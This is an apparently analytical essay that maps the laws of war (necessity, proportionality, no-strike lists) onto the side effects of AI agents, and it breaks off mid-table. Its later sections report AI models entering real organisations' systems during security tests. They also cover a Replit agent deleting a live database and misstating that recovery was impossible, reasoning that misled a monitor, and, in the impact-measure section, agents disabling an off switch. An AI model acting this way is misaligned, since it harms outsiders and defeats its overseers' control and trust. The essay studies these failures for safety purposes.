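Decision-support software, which analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action, could make this worse. It can produce recommendations faster than people can examine them, and Dorsey warns that officers may come to trust its results too readily and lose the skill to question them. The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023) reports the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock's related conclusion that such systems could not then make the value judgements proportionality requires.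 Software has improved much since 2023, so that conclusion may not last. Dorsey's warning about anchoring is more durable, because even an accurate estimate could make a commander stop looking for alternatives.

How far each side is right probably depends on the value chosen. A value of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior fighter can become a quota, particularly when software supplies a long list of fighters, but a value of zero can't because it leaves nothing to use up. However, low values give an officer who wants to avoid a call to headquarters a reason to accept an estimate of zero deaths without much checking.

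### Checking what happened

After an attack, analysts are supposed to assess how much collateral damage it did. Like Lewis, Garlasco complains that the US military does not check its estimates against the results. He told Defense Daily that this is because the military stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. Garlasco had investigated air strikes in hostile areas for the United Nations and saw no reason why the Pentagon could not do the same, despite the danger.

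In 2022, the United States launched a strategy called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response to reform its practice. Planners were to map where civilians were in real time and analyse the risks in depth before an attack (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (Myers, 2023) reported in December 2023 that the policy now covered the whole Defense Department. The department also opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence that year.

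The Trump administration dismantled most of this in 2025. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the centre went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. It scrapped its database of civilian harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents, such as the February 2026 American attack on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Allam reports that the administration also lowered the level of authority needed to approve lethal force, which is the opposite of what a cut-off value is meant to do.

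*Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth polled top commanders in 2025 and that all of them wanted to keep the programme intact. By August 2026, after heavy criticism, the department was considering reversing some of the cuts. In September, however, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting on protecting civilians held by a multinational group it had co-founded, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

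The Pentagon still publishes a count of civilian deaths, but CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the 2025 figure omits deaths from American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, writes that the military has not accounted for dozens of victims that year. Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced the harm. That is plausible, but the centre's effect is hard to measure because it never reached full capacity.

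### What an agent may never do

A company can write a no-strike list for its AI agent, covering effects that no task justifies. The list might rule out deleting backups, changing the payroll or sending customer records outside the company. As in the military system, any employee should be able to add an item quickly, while removing one should require a named person and a written reason. The agent should never be able to remove anything.

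The list should name functions as well as objects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow a computer network to be put on a no-strike list because it supports, for example, a hospital. A rule that protects only the payroll database would not stop an agent from switching off the server that sends the payments.

Exceptions should expire automatically. If the company lets the agent edit the payroll during a move to new software, that permission should end when the move does. Some items belong on a restricted list, which limits what the agent may do to them. For example, the agent may pause a customer database but not delete it.

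### When an agent should ask

Other effects are acceptable only if the principal agrees to them. Stopping to ask has a cost, so an agent needs some way to decide when it is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that the principal would object to an action, L the loss if the agent went ahead anyway, and c the cost of asking. If the principal's answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

q · L > c

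Suppose an agent is about to delete a report that would take 10 hours to rewrite, and asking the principal first would take five minutes. If there is a 2% chance that the principal would object, the expected loss is 0.02 × 600 = 12 minutes, so the agent should ask. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected loss is three minutes, so the agent can delete the report without asking.

Soldiers may die while a commander under fire waits for a decision from above, which is why armies exempt troops in contact with the enemy from many procedures. An agent can usually send a message and work on something else while it waits. If nobody answers, it should not treat silence as approval. Waiting occasionally does damage, for instance when an intruder is copying customer records. The principal can prepare for such cases by authorising a narrow step that is easy to reverse, such as disconnecting the affected machine.

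The agent estimates q and L itself, and it could learn to underestimate them to avoid interruptions. The principal should therefore add fixed triggers that do not depend on those estimates, such as any permanent deletion of another person's files. A numerical trigger also has to apply to the whole job. If it applied to each batch separately, an agent that must ask before deleting more than 20 files could delete 100 in five batches of 20 without asking.

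A person who sees 200 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them. Grouping related requests helps, and each request should state the expected loss and the best alternative. Gersten's story leaves open whether Austin was really reviewing the requests, but a company can check its own staff by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that anyone paying attention would refuse. If people approve it, the company should cut the number of requests or give the job to somebody with more time.

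### What to check afterwards

Checking afterwards suits effects that are small or easy to reverse, because a review cannot restore a deleted file that had no other copy. Reviewers can check a random sample rather than every action. If 5% of an agent's supposedly harmless actions did some damage, a random sample of 50 would include at least one harmful action about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92). A sample of 10 would do so only about 40% of the time.

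The reviewer should compare the measured harm with what the agent predicted and adjust the limits to match. If an agent may delete up to 20 files without asking, and its deletions do twice the harm it predicts, the company could lower the limit to 10 until the predictions improve. The company should also keep the records of past damage where the team running the agent cannot delete them, since that team may not want its mistakes counted.

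## Building the tests into an AI agent

Engineers began building parts of this legal sequence into machines well before language-model agents existed. In work published from 2007 to 2009, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" to stop armed robots from breaking the laws of war. Researchers studying side effects instead tried to score change in general. Companies that run AI agents today rely mostly on written guidance, requests for approval and limits on what an agent can access. Each approach includes only some of the legal tests.

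### The ethical governor

Arkin named the governor after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between a robot's control software and its weapons, and it can block any attack the software proposes. Arkin's team at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype for a simulated drone. Before a mission, people authorise the drone to use lethal force and accept responsibility for it. Each time the drone then proposes an attack, the governor takes these steps:

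1. It checks whether the drone has identified the target with enough certainty. People set the threshold before the mission.
2. It compares the attack with a list of prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. A single match blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether the mission's orders require an attack on this kind of target. If they do not, the drone holds its fire.
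4. It searches for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with an acceptable amount of collateral damage.

The third step is stricter than the law, which lets a commander attack a lawful target without orders. The stricter test would suit an AI agent, since the lack of a rule protecting something is no reason for the agent to destroy it.

The search in the fourth step begins with the most effective weapon. The governor estimates the casualties and building damage for every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target without breaking a prohibition, and keeps the least harmful point. If even that point would do too much harm, it switches to a less effective weapon and searches again. When no weapons are left, it blocks the attack.

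A table tells the governor how much harm is too much. Its values are hypothetical:

| Importance of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The table's first column, which Arkin's team calls "military necessity", measures what the attack would gain, so the table is a proportionality test. It replaces v, the amount of harm that success would justify, with four coarse levels. Somebody must still rate each target before the governor can use these levels. The scale has no level above "high", so the table sets no ceiling for the most important targets.

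In one demonstration, the drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocks the attack because it prohibits attacks on any target near a cultural landmark. The underlying legal rule forbids attacks on the landmark itself, so the programmers made the rule stricter when they coded it.

In another demonstration, an enemy convoy is close to a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. Hitting the hospital is prohibited, and hitting the flats would do more harm than a target as unimportant as the convoy could justify. The governor finds a release point that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

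The search order affects this result. The drone carries two bombs, each with a 90% chance of destroying the convoy, and four missiles, each with a much smaller blast and a 20% chance. The governor checks the bomb first and stops once it finds an acceptable release point, so it never evaluates the missiles. If the missiles' chances are independent, firing all four would destroy the convoy about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59), probably without hurting anyone in the taxi.

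Suppose the taxi holds two people. The bomb then kills two more people and raises the chance of success by 31 percentage points. On the marginal reading of necessity, that is acceptable only if certain success would justify at least 2 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 6.5 civilian deaths, which seems far too many for a target rated 2 out of 5. The governor searches for the least harmful way to use a weapon, but it does not check whether a less effective weapon would do much less harm.

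### What its critics say

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, the robotics professor Sharkey (2012) separates the easy proportionality problem of choosing the weapon that does the least damage from the hard one of deciding whether to attack at all. In an attack near a school with 200 children, good software might reduce the deaths to 50, but somebody still has to decide whether any target is worth the lives of 50 children. The governor takes this decision from its table, so whoever fills in the table has made it in advance, for a whole class of targets, without seeing the school.

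Sharkey also points out that the governor cannot perceive targets itself. It relies on other systems to identify them, and in 2012 no reliable systems for this existed. An AI agent's safety check has the same weakness if it relies on the agent to identify the old database.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) doubts that any algorithm could weigh harm against advantage, because the answer depends heavily on context. A robot aircraft might correctly find an enemy leader in a city just as a school bus drives into view. The military value of killing that leader might also change from day to day. Software has improved greatly since 2012, which weakens the argument that a machine could not keep up with such changes. But even a machine that notices the bus immediately needs a value for v, and the experts whom De Wijze and colleagues questioned could not agree on one.

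Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects the use of AI to change targeting law. The law leaves commanders a wide margin of judgement, but AI systems need precise parameters. He argues that the rules will become more objective as armies translate the law into those parameters. That could make decisions more consistent, but it could also give the people who configure the software a power that states never agreed to give anyone.

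The name "governor" may mislead too. Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, argues that it hides a clash of interests that the steam governor never involved. The owner of a steam engine does not want it to explode, but an army that is losing a battle has a reason to loosen the controls on its robots. Arkin's design partly guards against this by requiring special "two-key" permission to change the prohibitions that come from the laws of war, but the rules of engagement change with each mission. An AI agent's principal can face the same temptation, particularly if strict settings slow the agent down and the harm falls on somebody else.

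Arkin argues that robots could follow the laws of war better than human soldiers, who sometimes act out of fear or anger. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) objects that comparison with human soldiers is the wrong standard. If a soldier negligently kills two civilians, it is no defence that other soldiers would have killed three. Both standards are useful for AI agents. A company choosing between an agent and a clerk can reasonably compare how many files each loses. But if an agent skips an easy check and destroys a file, a clerk's worse record does not excuse the loss.

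Sparrow accepts that robots might distinguish lawful targets reliably in narrow settings. There are few civilians under the sea, for example, so a robot that hunts submarines faces an easier problem than one that patrols a city. A post on the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that a commander can judge proportionality before sending the weapon out. It adds that a South Korean sentry robot reportedly has an autonomous mode, but that its operators use a mode in which it consults them before firing. In both arguments, a person makes the difficult judgement in advance.

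Armies do not seem to have adopted anything like the full governor. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, report that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality or collateral damage estimation into military AI systems, and they suspect that building them may not be technically possible. The governor's computation is simple enough, but supplying it with accurate estimates and defensible values is much harder.

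### Proving that an act is permissible

Other researchers have tried to turn the moral reasoning behind these rules into formal logic. The doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle in the ethics of war and self-defence, says when a person may do something that has both good and bad effects. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, state it as conditions for a program to check:

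- Nothing forbids the act itself.
- The good it does outweighs the bad by more than a set amount.
- The agent intends only the good effects.
- The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
- The act is unavoidable, and the agent would rather not have to do it.

In two short simulations, Bringsjord and colleagues' program proved in less than a second that it should lock an attacker's gun, and in three seconds that it should let the police fire. The fourth condition would catch an agent that deletes a failing test to make a program appear to work. The fifth condition is the closest to necessity, but the researchers left it for future work. It requires the program to reason about what would have happened otherwise, which is hard to compute.

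### Low impact, with the result exempt

Research on impact measures started from a fear of very powerful AI systems rather than from the laws of war. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine a system that shuts down the internet because its goal is to filter spam. They use the general penalty formula in the form

U = u − μ · R

where u is the task reward, R the impact and μ its weight. They also put an upper limit on u, so that no achievement is valuable enough to justify an enormous impact.

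Their baseline is a world in which nobody ever managed to turn the system on. To compare the two worlds, they would track millions or even billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai. If w is one possible combination of those facts, then

R = the largest value, over all w, of |P(w, if on) − P(w, if off)|

A system that took over the world would inevitably disturb some of them. Small accidents barely raise R, because the formula compares probabilities. Suppose the system makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter who then decides a close election. Nobody could have predicted that result from the breakfast, so R stays low.

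Because this formula also penalises the change that the task requires, Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a very high μ, at which the system does nothing, and lowering it until the system does something useful. They warn that a designer could make a million tiny reductions with no result and then, with the next one, jump past the useful range into the dangerous one. There may also be no useful range, as with the twenty boxes.

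They therefore suggest exempting the desired effect, since people can describe what they want much more easily than everything they fear. One way is to exempt the system's output. If the system sends a message, R compares the world with one in which a random process sent the same message. The system then gains nothing from changing the world in other ways, but R does not penalize the message itself, however dangerous its contents.

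Another way is to exempt a sign of success from the penalty. Suppose the system recommends one stock out of a thousand, and the system's owners will announce in a year whether that stock has beaten all the others. R then compares the world with one in which the owners picked a stock at random and were lucky, a 1 in 1,000 chance. The system receives no penalty for the profit, but it would receive a large one for manipulating the market to produce that profit, because a lucky guess would not have affected the market.

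This is the closest an impact measure comes to the legal definition of a military objective, and like that definition, it fails when the objective is too broad. If the sign of success is a lower cloud bill, the agent will be penalized little for deleting old machines, because that is how bills usually fall.

Armstrong and Levinstein also use the fact that several agents can have a large impact together even when each would have little alone. To deflect an asteroid with a laser, they would have one system calculate the horizontal aim and another the vertical, each optimizing only for worlds in which the other is switched off. Each system's predicted effect is therefore small, but their combined outputs let the laser hit the asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein list this as a known risk of their approach, because small harms can add up in the same way.

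### Counting lost possibilities

Later impact measures count what an agent makes impossible. The simplest version asks only whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. Its penalty is therefore at its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, and breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to correct this. Let N be the number of possible states, and let R(s; x) measure how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. The distance between the agent's state s and the baseline s′ is then

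d = (1/N) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where the sum runs over every state x. In the simplest case, R is 1 if the agent can reach a state and 0 if it cannot, and d is the share of states that the agent has put out of reach. A room with ten vases, each either intact or broken, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Breaking a vase puts half of the remaining states out of reach:

| Vases broken | Simplest version | Relative reachability |
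|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 |

The penalty now grows with the damage, but each additional broken vase adds less to it. The first adds 0.5 and the tenth about 0.001, so an agent whose task requires it to break one vase has little reason to spare the rest. Under the proportionality rule, the tenth death counts as much as the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value most, which could correct this, but somebody would have to supply the weights.

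The attainable utility measure, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed in 2019 and 2020, looks at goals instead of states. Let V(s; k) be the most reward that the agent could still earn from state s if its goal were k. With M different goals, the distance is

d = (1/M) · Σ |V(s′; k) − V(s; k)|

The absolute value also penalizes the agent for becoming more able to achieve other goals. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small game where an off switch would stop the agent before it finished. With doing nothing as the baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents also penalized for gains left it alone. But many useful tasks create new possibilities, so an agent that repairs a crashed server would be penalized for the result its principal wanted.

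Turner and other colleagues later reported that their agents in SafeLife finished their tasks and avoided many side effects. They calculated the penalty used in training from a single randomly generated goal.

Krakovna and four co-authors proposed the future-tasks method in 2020. It replaces the penalty with a bonus for leaving the world in a state where the agent could carry out whatever task comes next. If F(k) is the probability that the next task is k, the bonus in a world without chance events is roughly

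bonus = β · Σ F(k) · min(V(s; k), V(s′; k))

Because of the minimum, the agent gets no bonus for tasks that would have been impossible had it done nothing, so it has no reason to keep a customer from eating the last dish. For any two numbers a and b, min(a, b) equals b − max(b − a, 0). Here b is V(s′; k), the value the agent would have had by doing nothing. The agent cannot change b, so the bonus ranks its options in the same way as a penalty of max(b − a, 0) for lost abilities. The method is therefore close to relative reachability, with tasks in place of states.

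Relative reachability, attainable utility and the future-tasks method all count the required effects in the total, so the agent makes the omelette only if β is low enough.

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the value with the best average result on a hidden score based on what the designer actually wanted. This was a fair way to compare penalties, but the hidden score already distinguished wanted changes from unwanted ones. An agent starting work in a new office has no such score for tuning β.

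The baseline is also hard to choose. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so spilling coffee over the seats looks harmless by comparison. They suggest using "follow the road" as the baseline, but acknowledge that such defaults are hard to define for every task. The exact version of their measure is also too slow to compute for anything much larger than a simple game, because it compares every possible state with every other. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, concludes that serious problems remain even in defining low impact.

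### Written guidance and asking first

Developers can describe unwanted side effects to a language-model agent in words. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which it revised in October 2026. In the September 2025 version, OpenAI asked its models to consider effects that the people they work for might not expect or want and, other things being equal, to choose plans whose side effects are small and easy to reverse. For long unsupervised jobs, the model and its user should agree on the scope of the work, including acceptable side effects and when the model must stop for approval.

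This applies only when other things are equal, so it is the third reading of necessity. It has the same gap, because it doesn't cover cases where the safer option is slightly slower or less reliable.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, deals more directly with the delay caused by asking. Anthropic wants Claude to take special care before potentially destructive actions, because pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay then. Claude should also look for ways to reduce the delay, such as sending a question and continuing with other work. If it cannot finish a task within the rules, it should report this instead of bypassing a safeguard. The defenders of Kriegsräson took the opposite view, that an army may break a rule if it cannot win otherwise.

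The constitution also lists considerations for judging harm, including how likely, severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects, and whether they have consented to the risk. Together these form a proportionality test without numbers. Considering consent partly answers the objection that some people gain nothing from the harm they suffer. But two copies or versions of a model could weigh the same considerations differently, as the military experts did.

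Sparrow argues that a machine needs the same judgement to recognise an ethically difficult question as to answer it. If people cannot trust its answers, they cannot trust it to decide when to ask a person either. This claim is too general, since a nurse may recognise that a case needs a surgeon without being able to operate. It is still a good reason to add fixed triggers, since a program can detect a command that permanently deletes files without understanding why deletion matters.

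### Limiting what an agent can reach

Permissions limit an agent even when it ignores its written guidance, provided it cannot get round them. Computer security has long had a principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the access its job requires. If a company wants an agent to shut down four test machines, it can give the agent permission only to stop those four. The agent then can't delete them or touch a fifth machine, however good its reasons seem. This resembles sending a robot only to places without civilians, since in both cases a person has made the difficult judgement beforehand.

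Such controls are developing quickly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system, launched in September 2026, that confines each agent to an isolated part of a computer. If an agent tries to leave, the system can cut it off from separate hardware. Other products give each agent its own identity, so a company can see what each agent did and withdraw its access.

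Least privilege applies a necessity test to an agent's access, not to its individual acts. An agent that has to remove three files from a folder of 200 may need a permission that lets it delete any of them. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that summarises customer complaints and emails the summaries to a manager needs to read customer records and send email. With both permissions, it could send the records to anyone. The company could prevent this by allowing the agent to email only the manager's address.

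The company also has to know what access the task needs before the agent has worked out how to do it. If the company grants too little, the agent will keep asking for more. A busy administrator may then grant broad access to stop the requests, much as an officer might set a high cut-off value to avoid phone calls at night.

Blycha and colleagues argue that a company can specify which resources an agent may reach without settling on whose authority it acts or who is liable for the damage. They propose registering every agent to a legally responsible person and checking each act, as it happens, against machine-readable contracts and laws. This would help establish who must pay for a deleted file, but not whether the deletion was worth it, unless somebody had written that judgement into the rules.

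### Legal tests and their counterparts

Nobody appears to have proposed necessity or proportionality as a general criterion for an AI agent's side effects. The governor applies both ideas to lethal force, as does the double-effect reasoner in its simulations. The impact measures do not draw on the law. The table below pairs each legal test or procedure with the closest AI equivalent built or proposed.

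| Legal test or procedure | Nearest AI counterpart | What the counterpart lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Military objective | Armstrong and Levinstein's exemption for a named result | A limit on how wide the result may be |
| Distinction | The governor's certainty threshold for identifying a target | An independent source of information about the target |
| Military necessity | Least-privilege permissions | A check that each permitted act is needed |
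| Feasible precautions and less harmful means | The governor's search of release points; OpenAI's preference for reversible plans | A comparison with options that work slightly less well but do much less harm |
| Collateral damage estimation | Relative reachability and attainable utility | Information about who bears the loss and how much it matters to them |
| Proportionality in attack | The penalty weight β; the governor's table of acceptable damage | An agreed value for the weight, and in the case of β, separate treatment of required effects |
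| No-strike list | The governor's prohibitions; permissions that an agent never receives | Protection against indirect harm, such as cutting off a server that a listed system needs |
| Casualty cut-off value | Mandatory approval before destructive commands | A running total of smaller harms that need no approval |
| Review after an attack | Logs that record each agent's actions | A comparison of the predicted harm with the actual harm |

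## Applying the full sequence to AI agents

Applying all the tests to one decision shows which steps a program can settle alone and which depend on a choice someone has to make for it. The server case below and its figures are invented, but the incidents and benchmarks that follow are real.

### A constructed case: the full server

A team tells its AI agent to free 500 gigabytes (GB) by evening on a server that several teams share. If the disk fills up, the service that runs on it will stop overnight, which would cost the company 40 hours of staff time. The agent finds three ways to free space:

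| Option | Space freed | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every file that nobody has opened for 90 days | 900 GB | Other teams lose 40 GB of files that have no other copy |
| Delete caches (temporary files that programs can rebuild) | 520 GB | Other teams lose three hours to rebuilding |
| Compress its own team's archives | 480 GB | None |

It can also do nothing, or spend 30 minutes asking somebody.

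The agent starts with the objective. The team asked for an amount of space, so no particular file is a target. If they had asked for "a clear-out of old files", losing the 40 GB would be part of the task. The purpose is to keep the service running, and 500 GB may be a round number that includes some margin.

Next, the agent should check the facts. A file that nobody has opened for 90 days could be a backup or last year's accounts, so disuse is weak evidence that nobody needs it. The agent should also confirm that programs can rebuild the caches and that the archives belong to its own team.

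Whether a deletion is necessary depends on the reading of that word and on whether 480 GB would be enough. Compressing harms nobody, so it needs no justification. The table shows which of the two deletions would count as necessary:

| Reading of "necessary" | 480 GB is too little | 480 GB has a 5% chance of being too little | 480 GB is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Old files, caches | Old files, caches | Old files, caches |
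| Indispensable | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Least harmful of equally effective options | Caches | Caches | Neither |
| Marginal (extra harm is worth the extra chance of success) | Caches | Neither | Neither |

Under the seemingly cautious "indispensable" reading, the service stops when 480 GB is too little. The agent could avoid losing the old files by deleting the caches, or avoid the rebuilding by deleting the old files. Neither harm is indispensable, so the agent may not cause either.

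The last two readings differ only in the middle column. There, deleting the caches removes a 5% risk of losing 40 hours, an expected saving of two hours, but causes a loss of three hours. The marginal reading would allow the deletion only if the risk were above 7.5% (3 ÷ 40).

The agent can largely avoid this question by combining options. If it can delete caches one at a time, it can compress the archives and then delete 20 GB of caches. That reaches 500 GB and delays the other teams by about seven minutes (180 × 20 ÷ 520), assuming rebuilding time is proportional to cache size.

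Seven minutes and three hours are both clearly proportionate to a night without the service. Whether losing the old files is proportionate depends on the weight given to irrecoverable loss. At half an hour per gigabyte, losing 40 GB counts as 20 hours, which is less than the outage, but at five hours per gigabyte it counts as 200 hours, which is more. Nobody has to choose between these weights while the caches are available, because every reading except "useful" already rules out deleting the old files.

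The last step is to decide whether to ask. Deleting all the caches risks 180 minutes and asking takes 30, so the agent should ask if the chance of an objection is above one in six. Compressing the archives and deleting 20 GB of caches risks only seven minutes, less than asking would take, so the agent should do both without asking and report what it did.

### The same server without the caches

If there are no caches to delete and 480 GB is too little, deleting the old files is the only listed option that works. It is useful, its harm is indispensable, and nothing less harmful works as well. The marginal reading then becomes the proportionality test, because the only other choice is to let the service stop.

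The result now depends on the weight given to irrecoverable loss, which was not needed before. Deleting the files is proportionate only if a gigabyte with no other copy is worth an hour or less (40 hours ÷ 40 GB). If there is only a 5% chance that 480 GB is too little, the deletion prevents an expected loss of just two hours, and the limit falls to three minutes per gigabyte, which is less than almost anyone would value irreplaceable work.

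The agent's team also has no authority to choose this weight for the other teams. A fixed rule that the agent must ask before permanently deleting other people's files would apply here. Asking takes half an hour, while at five hours per gigabyte, even a 1% chance of an objection means an expected loss of two hours.

The agent can compress the archives while it waits. It needs only 20 GB more, so it can ask to delete that much instead of all 900 GB of old files. A random 20 GB of those files would include only about 0.9 GB with no other copy (20 × 40 ÷ 900), and the agent could reduce that to zero by choosing only files with a confirmed second copy.

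If nobody answers by evening, the agent should leave the other teams' files alone and warn that the service may stop, because the company can restart a service but cannot restore a file that had no copy. This default could be disastrous if the service supported hospital equipment, so the team should say in advance what the agent may do in that case.

### Four security tests that reached real systems

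Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, a model was instructed to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic examined the models' behaviour by replaying parts of the tests with small changes. None of the original instructions stated which systems the models were allowed to attack, so the people who set the tests had left the objective too wide from the start. The last column of the table shows where each model then made its first error.

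| Model | What happened | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Facts about the surroundings |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for the fictional one, downloaded its users' data and deleted records | Objective |
| Internal research model | Lost its target, looked for others and broke into an outside organisation's system | Search for alternatives |
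| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried to give up, could not, and broke into an outside organisation's system | Referral |

Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence in isolation, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized this in only about 1% of its actions.

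Mythos 5 might have gone ahead even if it had read the evidence better. When researchers added stronger signs that the systems were real, it mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same. Only an explicit statement that it was on the public internet kept it from publishing the package by its original route. In one replayed exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1–2% when the researchers asked why it was going ahead. Solving an exercise comes nowhere near justifying even a 5% chance of attacking strangers, so the model also failed the proportionality test.

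When researchers questioned Opus 4.7, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real, but in 75% it also said that it was authorised to enter the company's systems. It had assumed this because the company was reachable and had almost the same name as the fictional target. When asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. In replays, further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to how often the model engaged with the company's system. A notice that access was not permitted reduced engagement from 69% to 23% of replays, and an explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. An agent should therefore have to name the person who authorised a target before it acts, just as American analysts must confirm that somebody has identified the target.

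The research model's target shut down automatically partway through the test. The model then searched for other ways to finish, including in strangers' systems. It tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It stopped once it recognised a real company, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that moment, so the organisation may have been lucky. In other replays, researchers added stopping to the model's alternatives by telling it that it could end an impossible task without a penalty, and it gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

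The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to stop after it accidentally made its own target unreachable, but a fault in the testing software blocked the command for abandoning the task. It tried to stop seven more times. The developers were therefore mainly responsible for the failure of referral. But neither silence nor a broken channel for asking counts as approval, and the model went on to attack other systems without ever questioning whether it had permission.

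Training may have made stopping harder for Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version partly on impossible tasks, where it earned reward only by accepting failure. It trained another version without those tasks and penalised it for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

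Reminders of the limits also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder to stay within the task's scope was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. If the company states the scope only once, at the start of a job lasting many hours, that statement may therefore have little effect by the end.

The reviewers also erred by relying on what the models said. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and accepted that the models had believed the systems were simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. A model's reasoning misled an automated monitor in the same way. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's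 actions when given the model's reasoning, and about 50% when given only the actions and their results. This is good evidence for hiding an agent's reasoning from whoever checks its target.

Closing the accidental internet connection would have prevented these four incidents but not corrected the behaviour. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In simulated versions of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both later models. These rates are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the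 behaviour.

### The Replit deletion

Referral also failed in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, Jason Lemkin's company. The agent did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. He had already told it when to ask, so it did not have to estimate whether he would object.

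The agent then misjudged whether anyone could undo the damage. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, and LatestLY reproduces his post saying the rollback had worked. The OECD's entry in its database of AI incidents, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), nevertheless refers to permanent data loss. Anyone using such records to estimate how much harm agents do would overstate the harm in this case.

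When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. That reply is poor evidence of the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a planning-only mode and automatic separation of development and live databases. The separation is the stronger remedy because it protects the live data even if an agent ignores an instruction to ask first.

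### Measuring damage that nobody asked for

The incidents show how a decision can go wrong, but they are poor evidence of how often agents do damage during ordinary work. In 2026, several research groups built benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, that give agents harmless requests and check for unrequested damage.

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the server example. It gives agents tasks that need something already in use, such as disk space, a graphics processor or a meeting room. In one case, an agent has to install software and finds the disk full. It clears the downloads folder and destroys a large file that another agent has just finished downloading.

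*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers office work with email, calendars and support tickets. The other three benchmarks cover coding agents. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *SNARE* (2026) check for any unauthorised action. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) pairs each task with one program that checks whether the agent completed it and another that checks for a particular kind of harm.

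| Source | Test tasks | What counts as damage | Share of runs with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
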